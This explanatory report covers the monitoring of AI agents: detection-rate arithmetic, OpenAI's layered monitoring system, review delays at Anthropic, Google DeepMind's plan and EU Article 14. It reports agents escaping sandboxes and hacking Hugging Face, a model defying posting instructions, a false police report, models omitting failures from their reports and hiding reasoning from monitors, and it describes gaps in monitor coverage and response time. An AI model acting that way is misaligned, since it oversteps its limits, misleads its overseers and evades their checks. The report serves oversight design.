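A weak monitor can sometimes match a strong one's detection rate if the operator lowers the threshold, but people then have to read many more alarms. In the earlier example, the online shop's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them contain misbehaviour. Suppose a strong monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 bad sessions and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,990. The engineers get about 109 alarms, which take about 9 hours to read at five minutes each.

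A weak monitor might need a false-alarm rate of 20% to catch the same 9 sessions. It would raise about 2,007 alarms, which would take 167 hours to read, a full day's work for 21 people. In general, if $B$ of $N$ sessions are bad and each alarm takes $m$ minutes, the daily reading time in hours is

$$H = \frac{m}{60}\,\bigl[d\,B + f\,(N-B)\bigr]$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Because $B$ is so small, nearly all of the reading time comes from false alarms.

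Now suppose that the shop's engineers only have time for 109 alarms a day. If they picked 109 of the weak monitor's 2,007 alarms at random, they would find about one bad session every two days. They would do better to read the alarms with the highest suspicion scores, which amounts to raising the threshold. How much better depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of good and bad sessions both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the weak monitor would detect about 42% of misbehaviour at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table assumes that the engineers recognise every bad session they read:

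| Monitor and alarms read | Alarms read per day | Reading time | Bad sessions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all alarms | 109 | 9 hours | 9 |
| Weak, all alarms | 2,007 | 167 hours | 9 |
| Weak, highest scores | 109 | 9 hours | About 4 |
| Weak, random alarms | 109 | 9 hours | About 0.5 |

With the same nine hours of work, the engineers miss about six bad sessions a day with the weak monitor and one with the strong monitor. Under the same assumption, the weak monitor's AUROC would be 0.93 and the strong monitor's 0.99, so an operator who compared only the AUROCs could easily underestimate the difference.

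### Conditions and responses

An operator with a weak monitor can hire more reviewers, accept more misses, or change what the workers may do. Which of these makes sense depends on why the monitor falls short:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The detection rate for the harm at stake is low, or nobody has measured it | People read more randomly chosen sessions, and the riskiest work waits until the operator has measured the rate |
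| The workers are far more capable than the monitor | Fewer permissions |
| The workers can take irreversible actions | Human approval before those actions |
| There are signs of collusion | Fewer workers, with less contact between them |
| Records are missing | A pause until the records are complete |
| The operator suspects the monitor of bias | People read more of the sessions that the monitor cleared |

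An operator needs the detection rate for the particular harm they fear, because an average can hide a weakness, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in AutoMonitor-Bench. If people also read a random share $s$ of the cleared sessions and recognise a share $r$ of the misbehaviour in them, the combined detection rate is

$$d + (1-d)\,s\,r$$

If a monitor detects 50% of data thefts and reviewers recognise 80% of those in the sessions they read, reading a tenth of the cleared sessions raises total detection to only 54%. To reach 80%, the reviewers would have to read three quarters of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a monitor is weak, but reviewers would need far more time to make up for the thefts it misses. If the sample shows that the monitor misses half of all data theft, the shop should restrict its agents' access to customer data.

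Giving workers fewer permissions is also the safest response when they are far more capable than the monitor, because it limits the damage from misbehaviour that nobody notices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment, and safeguards that block actions. Isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face attack, so an operator still needs to monitor sandboxed workers.

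The case for human approval depends on the size of the possible loss and on how likely the monitor is to miss a harmful action. Asking a person first is worth the cost if

$$p\,(1-d)\,r\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful actions that the person recognises, $L$ is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the release agent's database deletions is harmful, that each harmful one costs the shop $50,000, and that an engineer recognises 80% of them in a check that costs $5. With a monitor that detects 60%, the check prevents an average loss of $16, so it is worth making. With a monitor that detects 90%, it prevents only $4. An edit that the engineer could undo for $100 would not be worth checking with either monitor.

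Approval helps much less when people stop paying attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who clicked through approval prompts, caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, even with the weaker monitor, the check on deletions would prevent only $2.72 in losses. The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely enough that the engineers read each request.

Even careful approval of individual actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model tried to recover other participants' private solutions from an evaluation's servers and got past a security check through a series of steps. OpenAI uses the case to show that a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable on its own.

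In another case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had stopped trying at the same point.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let it continue if it was a false alarm. This spreads the reviewing among the people who set the tasks and know what they permitted, but it could also make each of them responsible for judging behaviour they have little experience with.

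When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. Those misses included a model's attempt to log in to other employees' machines without good reason, which another company might have rated as serious.

Operators who see signs of collusion should run fewer agents, because the number of possible pairs falls faster than the number of agents. Going from 20 agents to 10 reduces the pairs from 190 to 45. A person can also more easily read the whole group's messages together when the group is smaller. At the shop, the engineer could let one agent finish its work before the next one starts, and inspect the shared files in between.

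Missing records justify a pause because neither a monitor nor a person can review what the system didn't record. Restarting the shop's agents before the log works again would create more activity that nobody can check.

If the operator suspects that the monitor is lenient towards certain workers, people have to read sessions it cleared and should choose those sessions without using its scores.

A pause is also appropriate when several of these conditions hold at once or when misbehaviour continues. Pausing can be expensive, but it gives people time to investigate. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen security and resumed on 1 October 2026.

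### OpenAI's system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after the Hugging Face attack. The system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has four layers. The early layers check a lot of activity with little computing power, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

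Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

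The random sample does little to raise the detection rate directly. If the probes catch 80% of misbehaviour, adding 5% of what they miss brings the total to 81%. The sample can also reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the probes don't recognise at all, but such misbehaviour would have to occur 59 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one case.

In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning of the most advanced models skip the probes and start at this layer. NDTV Profit reports that both are checked at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent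 could work without being checked during a long turn.

Layer 2 is an agent that investigates whatever the reviewer flagged. It can read the agent's full history, find out what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may have to stop, such as an escape from an isolated environment, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

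Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including evaluations and training. Its security investigator compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and reports of earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. The system therefore depends less on the worker's own account. For other work, the layer 2 investigator can alert people directly.

Investigating agents can do much of the reading that a weak first monitor creates. If the shop had an agent that dismissed 95% of the weak monitor's false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, the engineers would get about 108 alarms a day instead of 2,007, and 8 of them would be real. They would be back to nine hours of reading, and the shop would need the more expensive model for only a fifth of its sessions.

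High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically while people investigate.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

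OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. The company also knew about the incident when it expanded the system, so the replay can't show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the evaluations in which the incident began. The replay is poor evidence that the new monitors are better than the old ones, because the old ones might also have raised an alarm if they had been running.

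A case from September is better evidence because it happened during live training. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But this is a single success, and it can't show how many other incidents the system missed.

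It also happened in the only kind of work where the system can wake someone at any hour. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from doing this for all work. Alerts about other work reach people only during working hours, and the company has switched them off altogether for internal Codex traffic.

Even 30 hours' warning could be too little if nobody reads alerts over the weekend. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on Friday would go unread for 63 hours if staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack that began on a Friday evening could be over by then, unless the system paused the agents automatically. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. With this safeguard, a false alarm at night would waste some computing time, but nobody would have to get up to deal with it.

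When the system flags a case involving an outside customer, it can pause the conversation and let the user review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It does not routinely send these cases to OpenAI's reviewers, and OpenAI's privacy commitments can limit how much context the monitor gets. Customers therefore take on more of the oversight, and some of them will have no security team.

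OpenAI has not published detection rates for the system. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the related models Terra and Luna, but acknowledges that it had optimised the prompt for Sol. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several vulnerabilities in the version used before the expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

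The company also leaves a model's training reward unchanged when the system flags its behaviour. If flagged behaviour lowered the reward, the model might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while behaving just as badly, which OpenAI says it has observed. The people who investigate alarms would then have less evidence.

### Slower review at Anthropic and three measures from Google DeepMind

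Human review is slower at Anthropic. Diario TI reports that METR's October review of the company's risk report criticised a delay of days before people read flagged transcripts. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. If that is right, the same safeguards would be less adequate for more capable models.

In one case, a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. Only a check before the action or a lack of internet access could have prevented the report. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

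How quickly people need to review an agent's transcripts depends on what the agent can do. If it can only edit a copy of the code and an engineer has to approve the release, a delay of a few days does little harm. But even a few hours can be too long if the agent can contact outside systems.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents like employees who might turn against the company. The plan proposes measuring a monitoring system by its coverage, its detection and its response time. Coverage is how much of the agents' activity the monitors read, and response time is how quickly someone or something intervenes. If the three are independent, the share of harm that the system prevents is roughly

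$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{share of responses in time}$$

With 95% coverage, an 80% detection rate and a timely response in half of cases, the system prevents 38% of the harm. Raising the detection rate to 95% with a stronger monitor would increase this to 45%. Responding in time in 90% of cases would increase it to 68%, even with the original monitor. An operator should therefore work out which of the three rates is lowest before paying for a more capable model.

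The weak point in monitoring differs between companies. Anthropic barely sampled some traffic, so the weak point there was coverage. OpenAI's weak point for its internal coding traffic is response time, because no alert reaches a person immediately. Google DeepMind has built a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark, based on an earlier prototype, but has not specified which parts of its plan are already in use. Diario TI found no published outside review of the company's system.

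### What people can check

Reviewers get tired, particularly when almost every alarm is false. With the strong monitor, one alarm in 12 is real, so an engineer who reads alarms all day finds a real case about once an hour. With the weak monitor, one alarm in 223 is real, so the engineer finds a real case about once every 19 hours of reading. The engineer could dismiss false alarms for two full working days and then need to recognise a real one on the third.

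Adding reviewers may therefore not solve the problem. Suppose engineers recognise 90% of the real cases when they come up once an hour, but only 60% when they come up every two or three days. The strong monitor and its reviewers would find about 8 of the 10 bad sessions, while the weak monitor would find about 5, even with 21 reviewers. These recognition rates are invented, but Anthropic's testers did far worse with their approval prompts.

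People can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that one OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that models had reached the open internet. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

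A more capable monitor might not have changed this, because people already had some of the information it could have given them. They needed a rule for what to do with it. The shop's rule might be that any contact with an unapproved outside address stops the agents, and that only the engineer on call can restart them. Agreeing on this in advance is easier than deciding during an important release whether a strange event is serious enough to stop work.

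Speed also limits human oversight. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until several days after the attack ended. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The agents did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, so a team that reviewed transcripts once a day could have found out only after most of the damage was done. When agents work this fast, software has to pause them so that people can decide whether they may continue.

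Five minutes per alarm is also too little time to read a whole transcript. The monitors in Ben-Levi and colleagues' tests read more than 30,000 tokens per transcript on average, or about 22,500 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour and a half for each one. Reading the strong monitor's 109 alarms in full would take about 164 hours, nearly as long as spending five minutes on each of the weak monitor's 2,007 alarms.

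In practice, a reviewer reads the passages that the monitor selected and its explanation for the alarm, so a weak monitor can mislead the reviewer. If it flags a session for the wrong reason and leaves out a login with a stolen password, the reviewer will probably dismiss the alarm. Reviewers need access to the full record and enough time to read it when an explanation seems odd.

Relying on the worker's own summary to save time is unsafe. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review on the blog thezvi of two models that OpenAI released after GPT-6 Astra, quotes the company's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. A worker might report that the release succeeded and leave out that the normal upload had failed, which is the fact that would make the engineer ask how the agent got in.

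Some work is also too specialised for the reviewer. An engineer who runs an online shop may be no better than the monitor at judging new encryption code. If so, passing the alarm to that engineer would not make the review more reliable. The shop could hire a cryptographer to review the change, or tell its agents to use an established encryption library that others have checked.

Despite these limits, people can improve on a monitor's verdicts if they review the right cases. Kale and colleagues found that having people review only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. One possible reason is that people dismiss many of the false alarms, so the operator can lower the monitor's threshold for flagging cases without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

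At a 1% false-alarm rate, the shop's weak monitor detected about 42% of misbehaviour. A 15-point gain from human review would raise that to about 57%, still far below the strong monitor's 90%, though the gain at the shop could easily be larger or smaller.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

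The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it isn't working properly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 14 also requires that the system help its overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

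The law does not set a minimum detection rate or specify how many reviewers are needed. If an operator had people, a stop button and a written procedure, but time to read only 109 of 2,007 alarms a day, it could be hard to argue that those people were overseeing the system effectively. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

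These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as lifts. The online shop's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself how much human oversight they need. If it used the same agents to screen job applicants, Article 14 would apply to that system.
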